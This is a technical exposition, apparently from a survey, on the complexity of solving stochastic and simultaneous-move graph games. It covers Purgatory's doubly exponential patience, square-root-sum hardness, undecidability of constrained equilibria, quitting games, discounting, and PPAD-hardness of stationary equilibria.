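Chance alone does not cause these difficulties. In a turn-based game with chance states, a state's value is the largest value among the next states if A moves there, the smallest if B moves there, and their probability-weighted average if chance does. Both players have optimal strategies that are pure and stationary. Once we fix these strategies, the only uncertainty left is chance, and the winning probabilities solve a system of linear equations. If the game's probabilities are rational, so are its values.

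With simultaneous moves, *v* appeared in a denominator, which made the equation quadratic.

In turn-based games with chance, A can win almost surely wherever A can win limit surely. A may still be unable to win surely, for example if A has to repeat a move that succeeds with probability 1/3 until it succeeds. Deciding whether a value exceeds a given threshold is in both NP and coNP, which means that "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that we can check in polynomial time. The proof of a "yes" is a good strategy for A, and the proof of a "no" is a good strategy for B. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem.

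Some games with simultaneous moves also behave this well. Bordais and colleagues prove that if every table is determined, both players have optimal pure stationary strategies for parity objectives, even with chance moves.

### Seven terraces

*Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, by Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, stacks copies of hide-or-run in a game called Purgatory. Dante starts on terrace 1 of *n* and wants to climb past terrace *n*. Every day Lucifer hides a penny, heads or tails up, and Dante guesses which side is up.

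| | Lucifer hides heads | Lucifer hides tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dante guesses heads | up one terrace | back to terrace 1 |
| Dante guesses tails | Dante loses | up one terrace |

With one terrace, this is the hide-or-run game, with guessing tails as running. With two, suppose Dante wants to lose with probability at most ε. He has to guess tails on terrace 2 with some probability *p*₂ > 0, because otherwise Lucifer could send him back forever. But *p*₂ can't exceed ε, because Lucifer might hide heads there. If Lucifer hides tails there, Dante needs about 1/*p*₂ visits to get past. Before each visit he must cross terrace 1, where Lucifer can hide heads and defeat him with probability *p*₁. His total risk is about *p*₁/*p*₂, so *p*₁ can be at most about ε². Each further terrace squares the probability again, so on terrace 1 of *n* it is about ε to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹.

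Every terrace has value 1, and the quadratic algorithm finds this quickly. But to win with probability 3/4 on seven terraces, Dante has to use a probability no larger than 1/12³², about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, even if he adapts to Lucifer's past moves. Lucifer can then keep him there for at least 2 × 10²⁵ years on average. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen suggest tossing a fair coin every day as a good practical strategy. It gets Dante out within a week with probability 1/128.

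With 40 terraces, the same bound gives a fraction whose denominator has about 300 billion digits. Writing out a near-optimal strategy in ordinary fractions therefore takes exponential time. Doubly exponentially small probabilities are enough in every reachability game, so this is the worst case, up to the constants in the exponent.

All of Lucifer's strategies are optimal, since he can't stop a patient Dante. In *Purgatory Duel*, a coin flip before each attempt decides which of the two players has to climb. If neither ever succeeds or loses, the player who wants to avoid the target wins. In *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015) prove that both players need doubly exponentially small probabilities in this game. Even in a game with only one state where the outcome is undecided, the probabilities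 may have to be exponentially small in the number of actions.

### Comparing a value with a fraction

Etessami and Yannakakis showed in *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2008) that deciding whether a game's value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. In that problem, we are given whole numbers *a*₁, …, *aₙ* and *k* and must decide whether √*a*₁ + … + √*aₙ* is greater than *k*. Nobody knows whether this problem is in NP, because the sum may be extremely close to *k* and nobody has found a good bound on how many digits we need to tell them apart.

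*Beyond Optimality* (2026) restates the construction. Each number gets a small game whose value involves its square root, and a single random move at the start picks one of these games. The value of the whole is

*D* + *E* · (√*a*₁ + … + √*aₙ*),

where *D* and *E* come from the construction. Comparing it with *D* + *E* · *k* answers the question.

Asadi and Chatterjee strengthen this result by multiplying margins, where a state's margin is A's winning probability minus B's when both play optimally. From two states with margins *x* and *y*, they build a state with margin *xy*/8. There, A picks one of two actions with probability 1/2 + *y*/4, and B picks one of two with probability 1/2 − *x*/4. The margin of a turn-based state can only be the largest, smallest or average margin of the next states.

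Multiplication quickly produces tiny margins. If we start from a margin of 1 and multiply each new margin by itself, the tenth product is 2⁻³⁰⁶⁹. With extra states that average and negate margins, a small game can carry out any short calculation that starts from 0 and 1 and adds, subtracts and multiplies. A's value at the final state is at least 1/2 exactly when the result is positive. Deciding whether such a result is positive is called PosSLP, which is at least as hard as the square-root problem. The construction needs no chance, each player has two actions, and every play ends. All its values are fractions, so the difficulty does not come only from irrational numbers.

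The best upper bounds now look like this for reachability:

| Question | Earlier bound | Asadi and Chatterjee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What are the values, to within ε? | TFNP with an NP solver | TFNP |
| Is the value at least α + ε, or at most α − ε? | NP ∩ coNP with an NP solver | NP ∩ coNP |
| Is the value at least α? | co-∃ℝ | ∃ℝ ∩ co-∃ℝ |

TFNP contains search problems that always have a solution and whose proposed solutions we can check in polynomial time. ∃ℝ contains the problems that we can translate in polynomial time into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ lies between NP and PSPACE, and co-∃ℝ contains the same problems with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

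A 2004 paper had already claimed the NP ∩ coNP bound, but its proof was wrong. The proof relied on guessing a strategy and checking it, and the strategy may be too long to write down, as Purgatory shows. Later researchers shortened the strategies by storing probabilities as floating-point numbers, but they still needed an NP solver to check them.

Asadi and Chatterjee avoid using the solver by including more in the proof, which contains a strategy for each player and lower and upper bounds on what the strategies achieve from every state. They write every number as a sum or difference of a few powers of two, with the exponents in binary. In this form 1/2 − 2^(−2ⁿ) is short, although its ordinary binary expansion has 2ⁿ − 1 significant digits.

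To check a lower bound, we compare the bound at each state with the average bound one round later, for every action of the opponent. This test alone does not rule out false bounds. Suppose A always hides in hide-or-run, and the proof gives a lower bound of 1 there. If B waits, the token stays put, so the bound is 1 in both rounds and passes the test, although A never gets home. Asadi and Chatterjee therefore multiply payoffs by a factor just below 1 for each round. The false bound now fails, because 1 is greater than 1 times the factor. They choose the factor so close to 1 that it hardly changes the values.

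*Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (Asadi, Saona and co-authors, 2024) lowered the upper bound for approximating values under parity objectives from PSPACE to TFNP with an NP oracle. Its algorithm takes polynomial time if the number of states is fixed.

Approximating values is therefore in TFNP for both turn-based games with chance moves and simultaneous-move games. A polynomial-time algorithm for simultaneous-move games would also solve turn-based games with chance moves in polynomial time. Whether that is possible has been an open problem for decades. Comparing a game's value exactly with a given number is in NP ∩ coNP when players take turns, but proving that it is in NP for simultaneous moves would also put the square-root sum problem in NP.

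## Look for randomised equilibria with several players

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-shot game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Hide-or-run has no equilibrium even with randomisation, although it has only a few states and two actions per player. So an endless graph game can fail to meet one of the conditions of Nash's theorem.

### What Nash's theorem requires

The theorem covers games in which finitely many players each choose, possibly at random, from finitely many pure strategies. A graph game with a deadline meets this condition because each player has to plan for only finitely many histories. Ummels and Wojtczak note that a game also meets it if the token can never return to a state it has left.

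Suppose hide-or-run has a deadline, so that A loses if still behind the hill after *n* rounds. Each player can plan to act in any one of the *n* rounds or never, where A acts by running and B by throwing. A loses only if both make the same choice, because if A runs first, A gets home, and if B throws first, A can walk home. This is matching pennies with *n* + 1 options. In their paper on mixed equilibria, Bouyer and colleagues show that the only equilibrium of such a game is for both players to choose every option with equal probability. A therefore wins with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), as value iteration gave for *n* rounds.

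Without the deadline there are infinitely many rounds to choose from, and no probability distribution gives them all the same weight. Games with infinitely many options can still have equilibria, because Nash's argument extends to many infinite sets of strategies when payoffs are continuous, meaning that a small change in strategies changes payoffs only a little.

In hide-or-run, payoffs are not continuous. If B never throws, A wins by running in any round, however late. The later A runs, the longer its play is the same as if it never ran, yet never running loses. Stationary strategies have the same problem. If B never throws, A wins with probability 1 by running with any fixed positive probability in each round, but never wins if it always hides.

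A deadline guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but recognising one can still be hard. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2025) studies games in which the deadline is written in binary and each strategy is a finite-state machine with random outputs. Deciding whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium in these games is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, even if the players take turns.

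Subgame-perfect equilibria are easier to check than Nash equilibria, although the notion is stricter. The problem of checking them is in PSPACE. For a subgame-perfect equilibrium, it is enough to check that, after every history, no player can gain by changing a single action. In a Nash equilibrium, players may plan bad actions after histories that never occur, so we have to work out a deviator's best complete plan.

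### Safety: an equilibrium exists, but it may need memory

If every player has a safety objective, a randomised equilibrium always exists, even with simultaneous moves and chance moves. Piercesare Secchi and William Sudderth proved this with strategies that depend only on the current state and on which players have already lost. Recording who has lost takes *n* bits of shared memory for *n* players. They asked whether stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state, would be enough. Hansen and Raskin showed that they are not, using a two-player turn-based game with no stationary equilibrium.

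On each turn, a player either quits or continues, with these results:

| Choice | Both win | Both lose | The other player's turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 quits | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Player 1 continues | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 quits | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Player 2 continues | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each time player 2 continues, player 2 loses with probability 1/4, after which the game goes on with only player 1's result undecided. If the game never ends, player 1 wins and player 2 loses with probability 1.

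Suppose both players use stationary strategies and player 2 quits with positive probability on each turn. Then one of them eventually ends the game. Both win with probability 2/3 if player 1 ends it and 1/3 if player 2 does, so player 1 should quit on every turn. But then player 2 should never quit. Whether player 2 quits or continues, both players have won with probability 6/16 before player 2's next turn. Player 2 has lost by then with probability 9/16 after quitting but 7/16 after continuing, so continuing leaves a larger chance of another turn.

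Now suppose player 2 never quits. Player 1 should then never quit either, because player 1 wins if the game never ends. But player 2 then loses and would rather quit, so the game has no stationary equilibrium. If player 2 never quits, player 1's probability of winning again jumps, from 2/3 if player 1 quits with any positive probability to 1 if player 1 never quits.

One bit of memory fixes this. Player 1 always quits. Player 2 continues until player 2 has lost, then quits on every later turn. Quitting at that point can't hurt player 2, and it means player 1 can't hope for the game to go on forever. Player 1 wins with probability 43/65, about 0.66, and player 2 with probability 8/13, about 0.62. If player 1 continued once instead of quitting, player 1's chance would fall to about 0.65.

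### Rewards on final states

In a terminal-reward game, each player gets a reward when the token reaches a final state, where it stays forever. If the token never reaches one, every player gets 0. Suppose that in hide-or-run A gets 1 for reaching home and −1 for being hit by the snowball, and B gets the opposite. This game has no equilibrium, for the same reason as the version in which A and B win or lose.

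Adding the same number to all of a player's payoffs does not change a game's equilibria, so adding 1 to every payoff seems to give a game with no negative rewards and no equilibrium. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Rupak Majumdar and Marcin Jurdziński claimed in 2004 that a game of this kind has no equilibrium, and Ummels and Wojtczak later repeated the claim.

Bouyer and colleagues found the mistake. The shift changes the rewards on the final states to 2 and 0, but an endless play still gives 0 when it should give 1. Suppose A always hides and B throws at once. A gets home and receives 2, the highest possible reward. B receives 0 and can't do better, because waiting forever also gives 0. These strategies are therefore an equilibrium of the shifted game. They aren't one in the original game, where B receives −1 and could get 0 by waiting forever.

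In the shifted game, both players have reachability objectives. A wants the token to reach home, and B wants it to reach the state where the snowball has hit A. In the previous section's version, which has no equilibrium, B only had to keep A from getting home, so B won the plays that never end.

Sources disagree about whether a concurrent game can lack an equilibrium when every player has a reachability objective. Alluwaym and colleagues write that such games need not have one, and cite a 1996 paper by János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and O. J. Vrieze. But Hansen and Raskin credit that paper only with games that have no *stationary* ε-equilibrium. From one of these they build a three-player reachability game without chance moves that has no stationary equilibrium, even an approximate one. The game might still have an exact equilibrium if players can use memory.

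Hansen and Raskin list the two-player question as open, and Rajasekaran and Vardi still describe it as open in 2025. The 2025 account is more convincing because it explains why the earlier counterexample failed and what the 1996 paper does show.

### How two players can force a third to toss a coin

Even where equilibria exist, we may want one with particular payoffs, and such an equilibrium can require exact probabilities. In a game like one used by Ummels and Wojtczak, player 1 can quit and get 1, or pass the token to player 2. Player 2 can quit and get 1, or pass the token to player 0. Player 0 then awards a prize of 2 to player 1 or player 2. Player 0 gets 1 if nobody quits and 0 otherwise.

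Suppose player 0 awards the prize to player 1 with probability *p*. Player 1 is willing to stay only if 2*p* ≥ 1, and player 2 only if 2(1 − *p*) ≥ 1. To keep both in the game, player 0 must therefore choose *p* = 1/2. In a pure profile, one of the other two would get nothing and prefer to quit, so player 0 gets nothing in any pure equilibrium.

This works because quitting gives a player more than nothing but less than the prize. In a turn-based game with no chance moves and only rewards of 0 or 1, a player who can force a positive reward by quitting can force a win, so that player will stay only if staying makes a win certain.

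That makes it easy to decide whether some randomised equilibrium lets player 0 win with probability 1. By Ummels's earlier argument, if the token enters a player's winning region in an equilibrium, that player wins with probability 1. So almost every play of the equilibrium passes the turn-based test. Player 0 also wins almost every play, so there is a play that passes the test and that player 0 wins. That play is the outcome of a pure equilibrium. We can therefore try each final state where player 0 wins, delete the winning regions of the players who lose there, and check whether the token can still reach that state from the start, all in polynomial time.

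With simultaneous moves, a player may be able to leave the main game for a game of matching pennies, which is worth exactly 1/2 even though every reward is 0 or 1. A version with *k* actions instead of two can be worth 1/*k*. The players can again use these values to force exact probabilities on each other, which makes the problem undecidable.

### Storing a computation in the payoffs

Bouyer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a three-player concurrent game with rewards of 0 and 1 on its final states has a randomised equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1. These games have no chance moves, and the players see only the states.

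The proof encodes a two-counter machine, which has a finite list of states and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each step can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it or test whether it is 0. These machines can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide whether one can run forever.

In the game, player 0 can get at most 1, and players 1 and 2 always share a total of 8. In an equilibrium where player 0 gets the maximum, the payoffs therefore have the form

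(1, 4 + *x*, 4 − *x*).

The number *x* serves as the machine's memory and can encode both counters, *c*₁ and *c*₂, for instance as *x* = 1/(2^*c*₁ · 3^*c*₂). Then *x* = 1 means that both counters are 0, and *x* = 1/12 means that the first is 2 and the second is 1.

The construction then needs parts that check how *x* changes. At many states, players 1 and 2 can each stop the game, which gives player 0 a payoff of 0. Player 0 therefore has to choose probabilities that give both of them a high enough expected payoff to continue.

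- **Rescaling module.** This module multiplies *x* by *k*, which is 1, 2 or 3. Roughly speaking, there is an equilibrium with payoffs (1, 4 + *kx*, 4 − *kx*) at its entrance exactly when there is one with payoffs (1, 4 + *x*, 4 − *x*) at its exit. To add 1 to the first counter, we use *k* = 2. If the number is 1/3 at the entrance, it has to be 1/6 at the exit. Player 0 has to choose one action at the entrance with probability exactly *kx*. Players 1 and 2 can also leave for matching pennies with *k* actions, which ensures that *kx* lies between 0 and 1.
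- **Testing module.** This module has two exits. If the equilibrium payoffs are (1, 4 + *x*, 4 − *x*) at one exit and (1, 4 − *y*, 4 + *y*) at the other, the whole module has an equilibrium in which player 0 gets 1 only if *x* = *y*. Its entrance then has payoffs (1, 4 + *x*/2, 4 − *x*/2).
- **Counting module.** For a fixed *k* of at least 2, the equilibria in which player 0 gets 1 have payoffs (1, 4 − 1/*k*ⁿ, 4 + 1/*k*ⁿ) for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus the limit (1, 4, 4).

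To test whether the first counter is 0, we can attach the counting module for *k* = 3 to the second exit of the testing module. The test succeeds only if *x* is 1/3ⁿ for some *n*, so *x* has no factor of 1/2. For example, it fails if *x* is 1/12.

The game has one part that sets up the start of the computation, one part for each state of the machine, and one part for each possible step. Bouyer and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which player 0 gets a payoff of 1 exists exactly when the machine has an endless valid run.

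So far the rewards range up to 8. To reduce them to 0 and 1, the proof replaces each final state with one more simultaneous choice, which simulates a chance move. Suppose player 1 should get 5 and player 2 should get 3. Each picks a number from 0 to 7. Player 1 gets all 8 if player 1's number minus player 2's leaves a remainder below 5 when divided by 8, and player 2 gets all 8 otherwise. If either player picks at random with equal probabilities, player 1 wins with probability 5/8 whatever the other does, so the expected rewards are 5 and 3. Dividing all rewards by 8 then leaves only 0 and 1.

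### From a good equilibrium to any equilibrium

We can use hide-or-run to turn this result into one about the existence problem. Given a game *G*, we add a starting state where player 0 chooses between entering *G* and playing hide-or-run as A, with player 1 as B. An equilibrium remains an equilibrium after any history that occurs with positive probability. Since hide-or-run has no equilibrium, player 0 can't enter it with positive probability in an equilibrium of the larger game. But if player 0 got less than 1 in *G*, they could do better by entering hide-or-run and running with a small enough probability. The larger game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when *G* has one in which player 0 gets 1.

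No algorithm can decide whether a three-player terminal-reward game has an equilibrium if rewards may be −1, 0 or 1. The negative rewards matter because shifting them gives hide-or-run an equilibrium.

With Büchi objectives, we can avoid the problem without negative rewards by making the hiding state one of B's targets, so that B wins if both players wait forever. The existence problem for randomised equilibria is therefore undecidable for Büchi objectives with three players, whereas it can be solved in polynomial time for pure equilibria. For reachability objectives, decidability depends on the open question above. If every such game has an equilibrium, the existence problem is trivial. If someone finds a game with non-negative rewards that has no equilibrium, Bouyer and colleagues expect their proof to extend to non-negative rewards and possibly to reachability.

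The construction implies that no algorithm can decide whether some equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given bound. In the version with rewards up to 8, the payoffs of players 1 and 2 always add up to 8, so the total reaches 9 only if player 0 gets 1. The construction also implies that no algorithm can decide whether a three-player safety game has an equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 0, although safety games always have an equilibrium. For two players, it is unknown whether the constrained problem with terminal rewards is decidable.

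### Turn-based games with richer rewards or chance

Ummels and Wojtczak prove that the constrained problem is undecidable even for turn-based games without chance moves, if the final states can carry any rewards. Their proof uses 14 players. Player 0 stores a counter value *i* by choosing a certain move with probability 2⁻ⁱ, and player 1 chooses the counter machine's steps. The other twelve enforce the right probabilities by quitting if player 0 deviates from them.

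For example, suppose the machine adds 1 to a counter, and let *c* and *c*′ be the probabilities that store it before and after. One guard's expected payoff from the two steps is

3/4 − *c*/4 + *c*′/2.

This must equal 3/4 at every such step. If a guard's total payoff were too low, that guard would quit. If it were too high, a second guard who shares the same rewards would get too little and quit. So *c*′ must be *c*/2, which is the correct probability for a counter that has grown by 1.

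The result is stronger than undecidability. No procedure can even confirm every "yes" answer in finite time while never giving a wrong one.

The turn-based problem with chance moves is undecidable even for pure strategies and rewards of 0 and 1. Ummels and Wojtczak (2009) prove this with nine players in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games*. Player 0 no longer randomises, but stores a counter as the number of times the token can return to a certain state. Chance moves turn this number into winning probabilities for the eight other players. The strategy profile is an equilibrium only if certain of these probabilities are exactly 1/3 at every step, which requires player 0 to update the counters correctly.

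The following table shows whether an algorithm can decide if player 0 gets the maximum payoff in some equilibrium.

| Moves | Chance moves | Rewards on final states | Strategies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn-based | no | 0 and 1 | randomised | polynomial |
| Turn-based | no | any | randomised | undecidable with 14 players |
| Turn-based | yes | 0 and 1 | pure | undecidable with 9 players |
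| Simultaneous | no | 0 and 1 | pure | polynomial |
| Simultaneous | no | 0 and 1 | randomised | undecidable with 3 players |

The constrained turn-based problem is also undecidable when the game has both chance moves and randomised strategies. Hansen and Sølvsten (2020), in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, report that later work reduced the number of players needed for undecidability from ten to five.

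Equilibria in such games can also require unlimited memory. Ummels and Wojtczak give a turn-based game with chance moves in which player 0 wins with probability 1 in some equilibrium, but not in any equilibrium with finite memory. The problem becomes decidable again if we ask only for equilibria in which each player either wins or loses with probability 1. For parity objectives with a bounded number of priorities, this restricted problem can be solved in polynomial time.

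### Stationary equilibria

If the players must use stationary strategies, the constrained problem is decidable, with or without simultaneous moves. A stationary strategy consists of finitely many probabilities, which we can treat as unknowns. Ummels and Wojtczak write polynomial equations and inequalities which require that the probabilities at each state add up to 1, that certain other unknowns equal the players' expected payoffs, and that no player can do better by deviating alone. The last condition is manageable because, once the other strategies are fixed and stationary, the deviator faces a single-player optimisation problem. The game has a suitable equilibrium exactly when the system has a real solution, so the problem is in ∃ℝ and therefore in PSPACE.

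Exact probabilities in these equilibria can be irrational even though the players take turns. For each fraction *p* between 0 and 1, Ummels and Wojtczak build a turn-based game in which player 1's highest payoff in any stationary equilibrium that satisfies player 0 is √*p*. By combining such games, they show that the problem with eight players is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots.

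Hansen and Sølvsten prove that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete. To show hardness, they encode systems of quadratic equations whose unknowns are non-negative and add up to 1, as the probabilities in a strategy do. The problem is already this hard for turn-based games with seven players if there are chance moves, and with thirteen if there are none. This is true even if the token can never return to a state it has left. In those games, we can easily find one equilibrium by working backwards from the end, but it may not be the one we want.

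If the token can return to earlier states, deciding whether any stationary equilibrium exists is also ∃ℝ-complete, both when all players have reachability objectives and when all have safety objectives. Hansen and Sølvsten prove this by attaching games that have no stationary equilibrium, much as hide-or-run was attached to *G* above.

The same method works for strategies with a fixed amount of memory if we treat each combination of a game state and a memory state as a single state, and then look for a stationary equilibrium. A practical search can therefore try one memory state, then two, then three, and so on. It will eventually detect a finite-memory equilibrium with the required payoffs if one exists. Otherwise it will run forever, and there is no general way to know when to stop it, because the constrained problem remains undecidable for finite-memory strategies, as Bouyer and colleagues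 show.

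## Settle for an approximate equilibrium or discount the future

Hide-or-run has no equilibrium, but it has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. If A runs with probability ε in every round and B throws in the first round, A can gain at most ε by deviating, and B can gain nothing.

We can also change the game by discounting later rewards or stopping play after a fixed number of rounds. Each of these approaches has its own drawback, and having players take turns reduces it for only some of them.

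### Two players always have an ε-equilibrium

Suppose each player collects a reward in every round and wants a high long-run average. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every such game with two players and finitely many states and actions has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, even with simultaneous moves and chance moves.

Reachability objectives fit this model if the state records which players' targets the token has visited, and those players get a payoff of 1 in every later round. A player's average payoff is then 1 if the token ever visits their target and 0 otherwise. So every two-player reachability game has an ε-equilibrium, although nobody knows whether it must have an exact one. Büchi objectives don't fit as easily, because the token can visit a target infinitely often but so rarely that the average payoff is 0.

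### Three players may have to take turns quitting

In a quitting game, each player decides in every round whether to continue or quit. The game ends as soon as somebody quits, and the rewards depend on who quit in that round. János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and O. J. Vrieze studied the following example in 1997.

| Who quits | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
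| 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the players use stationary strategies and quit with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ in each round. Player 1 gets 1 − *q*₃ on average by quitting at once, and

(3*q*₃ − 2*q*₂*q*₃) / (*q*₂ + *q*₃ − *q*₂*q*₃)

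by never quitting. If *q*₃ is positive and *q*₂ is no larger than *q*₃, never quitting is better. So if all three quit with positive probability in an equilibrium, *q*₂ must be larger than *q*₃. By symmetry, *q*₃ must be larger than *q*₁, and *q*₁ larger than *q*₂, which is impossible.

Now suppose player 3 never quits. If player 1 sometimes quits, player 2 waits to collect 3, and player 3 gets 0 but could get 1 by quitting. If player 1 never quits either, player 1 gets 0 but could get 1 by quitting. The same argument works if player 1 or player 2 never quits, so there is no stationary equilibrium. A similar calculation rules out stationary ε-equilibria when ε is small.

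The players can reach an exact equilibrium by taking turns, though they have to count rounds. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in the first round, player 2 in the second, player 3 in the third, and so on in rotation. The expected rewards at the start are 1, 2 and 1. Player 1 gets 1 by quitting and expects 1 from waiting. Player 3 would also get 1 by quitting immediately, and player 2 would get only 1/2, so nobody gains by deviating.

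We can turn this game into a reachability game by dividing the rewards by 3 and using chance moves to make them winning probabilities. The resulting game is therefore a counterexample to the claim in the 2004 paper by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński that reachability games with any number of players always have stationary ε-equilibria. Hansen and Raskin's three-player reachability game is another counterexample.

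### Four or more players

Eilon Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player quitting game has an ε-equilibrium that is either stationary or, as in the example, lets at most one player quit with positive probability in each round. Solan and Vieille found a four-player game that has ε-equilibria but none of either form. It is unknown whether every four-player quitting game has an ε-equilibrium. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) still lists the question as open for general stochastic games with three or more players.

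Every quitting game, with any number of players, has an ε-equilibrium if the players share a source of randomness. Solan and Solan (2017) prove this in *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* by letting all players see the same random number between 0 and 1 at the start of each round.

Their proof shifts each player's rewards so that quitting alone pays 0, then puts the rewards from player *i* quitting alone into column *i* of a matrix *R*. In the three-player example,

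*R* = [0, −1, 2; 2, 0, −1; −1, 2, 0],

where semicolons separate the rows. They ask whether, for every vector *q*, there are vectors *w* and *z* without negative entries such that

*w* = *q* + *Rz*, and for each player *i* either *wᵢ* = 0 or *zᵢ* = 0.

We can read *z* as the weight on each player's quitting and *w* as the resulting payoffs. The last condition requires anyone who quits to get exactly the payoff from quitting alone. If the matrix fails this test for some *q*, the game has an ε-equilibrium without any signal. If it passes for every *q*, the signal picks one player at a time, who quits with a small probability. The proof first sets aside players it can safely ignore. A matrix with the example's pattern of signs passes exactly when its determinant is positive, and here the determinant is 7.

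Players can sometimes produce the signal themselves. If two of them each have two ways of continuing, each can pick one at random, and everybody checks whether the picks match. As long as one of the two picks with equal probability, a match has probability 1/2, so neither can bias the result alone. Solan and Solan (2019), in *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive General Quitting Games*, note that this is enough for an equilibrium without an outside signal when no reward is negative and endless play gives reward 0.

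Chance events can also guarantee an approximate equilibrium. In a stopping game, the rewards for quitting may change from round to round with random events that everyone observes. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) proves that such a game has an ε-equilibrium for any number of players if, after every round, each possible infinite sequence of future events has probability zero. A public coin toss each round meets this condition, even if the coin is biased, but not if the chance of heads halves every round, because there is then a positive probability that heads never comes up again. With three players, an ε-equilibrium exists without this condition.

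### How small the probabilities get

Even when we know that an ε-equilibrium exists, we may not be able to write it down. In Chatterjee and colleagues' analysis of games with several players, whether we can depends on the objectives.

Some games in which at least one player has a reachability objective require doubly exponentially small probabilities in every ε-equilibrium, as Purgatory does for two opposed players. All the players may need such probabilities, including those with safety objectives.

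If all players have safety objectives, there is always an ε-equilibrium whose probabilities are at most exponentially small, and some games need probabilities that small. These probabilities have polynomially many digits, so we can write the strategies out in full. When the number of players is fixed, we can check them in polynomial time, which puts the search for an ε-equilibrium in TFNP.

### Discounting makes payoffs continuous

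Another way out is to make each player care less about later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the payoff is the expected value of

(1 − γ)(*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …),

where *rₜ* is the reward in round *t*. All the rewards after round *n* together have weight γⁿ. Two strategy profiles that behave almost alike for the first *n* rounds therefore give almost the same payoffs, which was not true in hide-or-run.

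Suppose getting home in the first round of hide-or-run is worth 1 to A, and each round of delay multiplies this by γ. If *v* is A's value, hiding while B waits is worth γ*v*. The calculation we used for the original game now gives

*v* = 1/(2 − γ*v*), and so *v* = 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)).

For γ = 0.99, there is an exact stationary equilibrium in which A runs and B throws with probability 1/11 each in every round, and A's value is 10/11. For γ = 0.9999, both probabilities are 1/101. As γ approaches 1, they approach 0 and A's value approaches 1. But if A never runs and B never throws, A gets nothing, so the limit of these equilibria is not an equilibrium of the original game.

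The general proof has the same structure as Nash's. When all the strategies are stationary, a player's values at the states solve a system of linear equations,

*V* = *r* + γ*PV*,

where *r* contains the expected rewards for one round and *P* the probabilities of moving between states. For γ < 1 the system always has exactly one solution, which changes continuously with the strategies. Without discounting it can have many. Since the payoffs are continuous and a stationary strategy consists of finitely many probabilities, a fixed-point argument works. Fink and Takahashi used this in 1964 to prove that every discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, with any number of players and simultaneous moves.

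The drawback is that the equilibrium depends on γ. Vieille's theorem gives a stronger guarantee, because the strategies it provides remain an ε-equilibrium for every γ close enough to 1.

### Taking turns no longer helps

A discounted game with one state is a one-shot game that the players repeat, and its stationary equilibria are those of the one-shot game. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players. PPAD contains the search problems that we can turn into the following puzzle. A short program describes an enormous graph in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given one end of a path, we must find another end. One always exists, but nobody knows how to find it in polynomial time.

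This hardness proof doesn't carry over to turn-based games, because in a game with one state only one player has a choice. But in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) prove that finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when players take turns. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that the problem is still hard with two players and a discount factor of 1/2, even if the goal is only an ε-equilibrium for some fixed ε. In *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, Hansen and Nie (2025) simplify the proof and show that the hardness holds for any ε below about 0.0006.

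Hansen and Nie turn a circuit into a game. Each wire becomes a state whose owner picks 0 or 1, and the probability of picking 1 represents the signal on the wire. Suppose player 1 owns the output *v* of a NOT gate and player 2 owns its input *u*. At *v*, player 1 can pick 1 and take a fixed reward, or pick 0 and send the token to *u*, where player 1 earns a reward if player 2 picks 1. Player 1 does better to pick 0 at *v* if player 2 usually picks 1 at *u*, and to pick 1 if player 2 usually picks 0.

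Rewards from later rounds add at most 1/12 to this comparison, too little to change its result. An OR gate works similarly, with a chance move that sends the token to one of two inputs. The circuit may contain loops, so all its signals must be consistent at once, and finding a consistent set of signals is PPAD-complete.

Turn-based discounted games can also force players to randomise. In another of Hansen and Nie's games, three players in a circle take turns to stop the game or pass. Each player most wants the next player to stop, but would rather stop than let the player after that stop. If player 1 always stops, player 3 passes, so player 2 stops, and then player 1 would rather pass. If player 1 always passes, the same reasoning shows that player 1 would rather stop. In the only stationary equilibrium, all three pass with the same probability, which can be irrational. In one version it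 involves √2 and is about 0.92.

Two-player turn-based games with rational rewards and probabilities always have a rational stationary equilibrium, and Hansen and Nie show that finding one exactly is PPAD-complete. Finding an exact stationary equilibrium with four players is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots.

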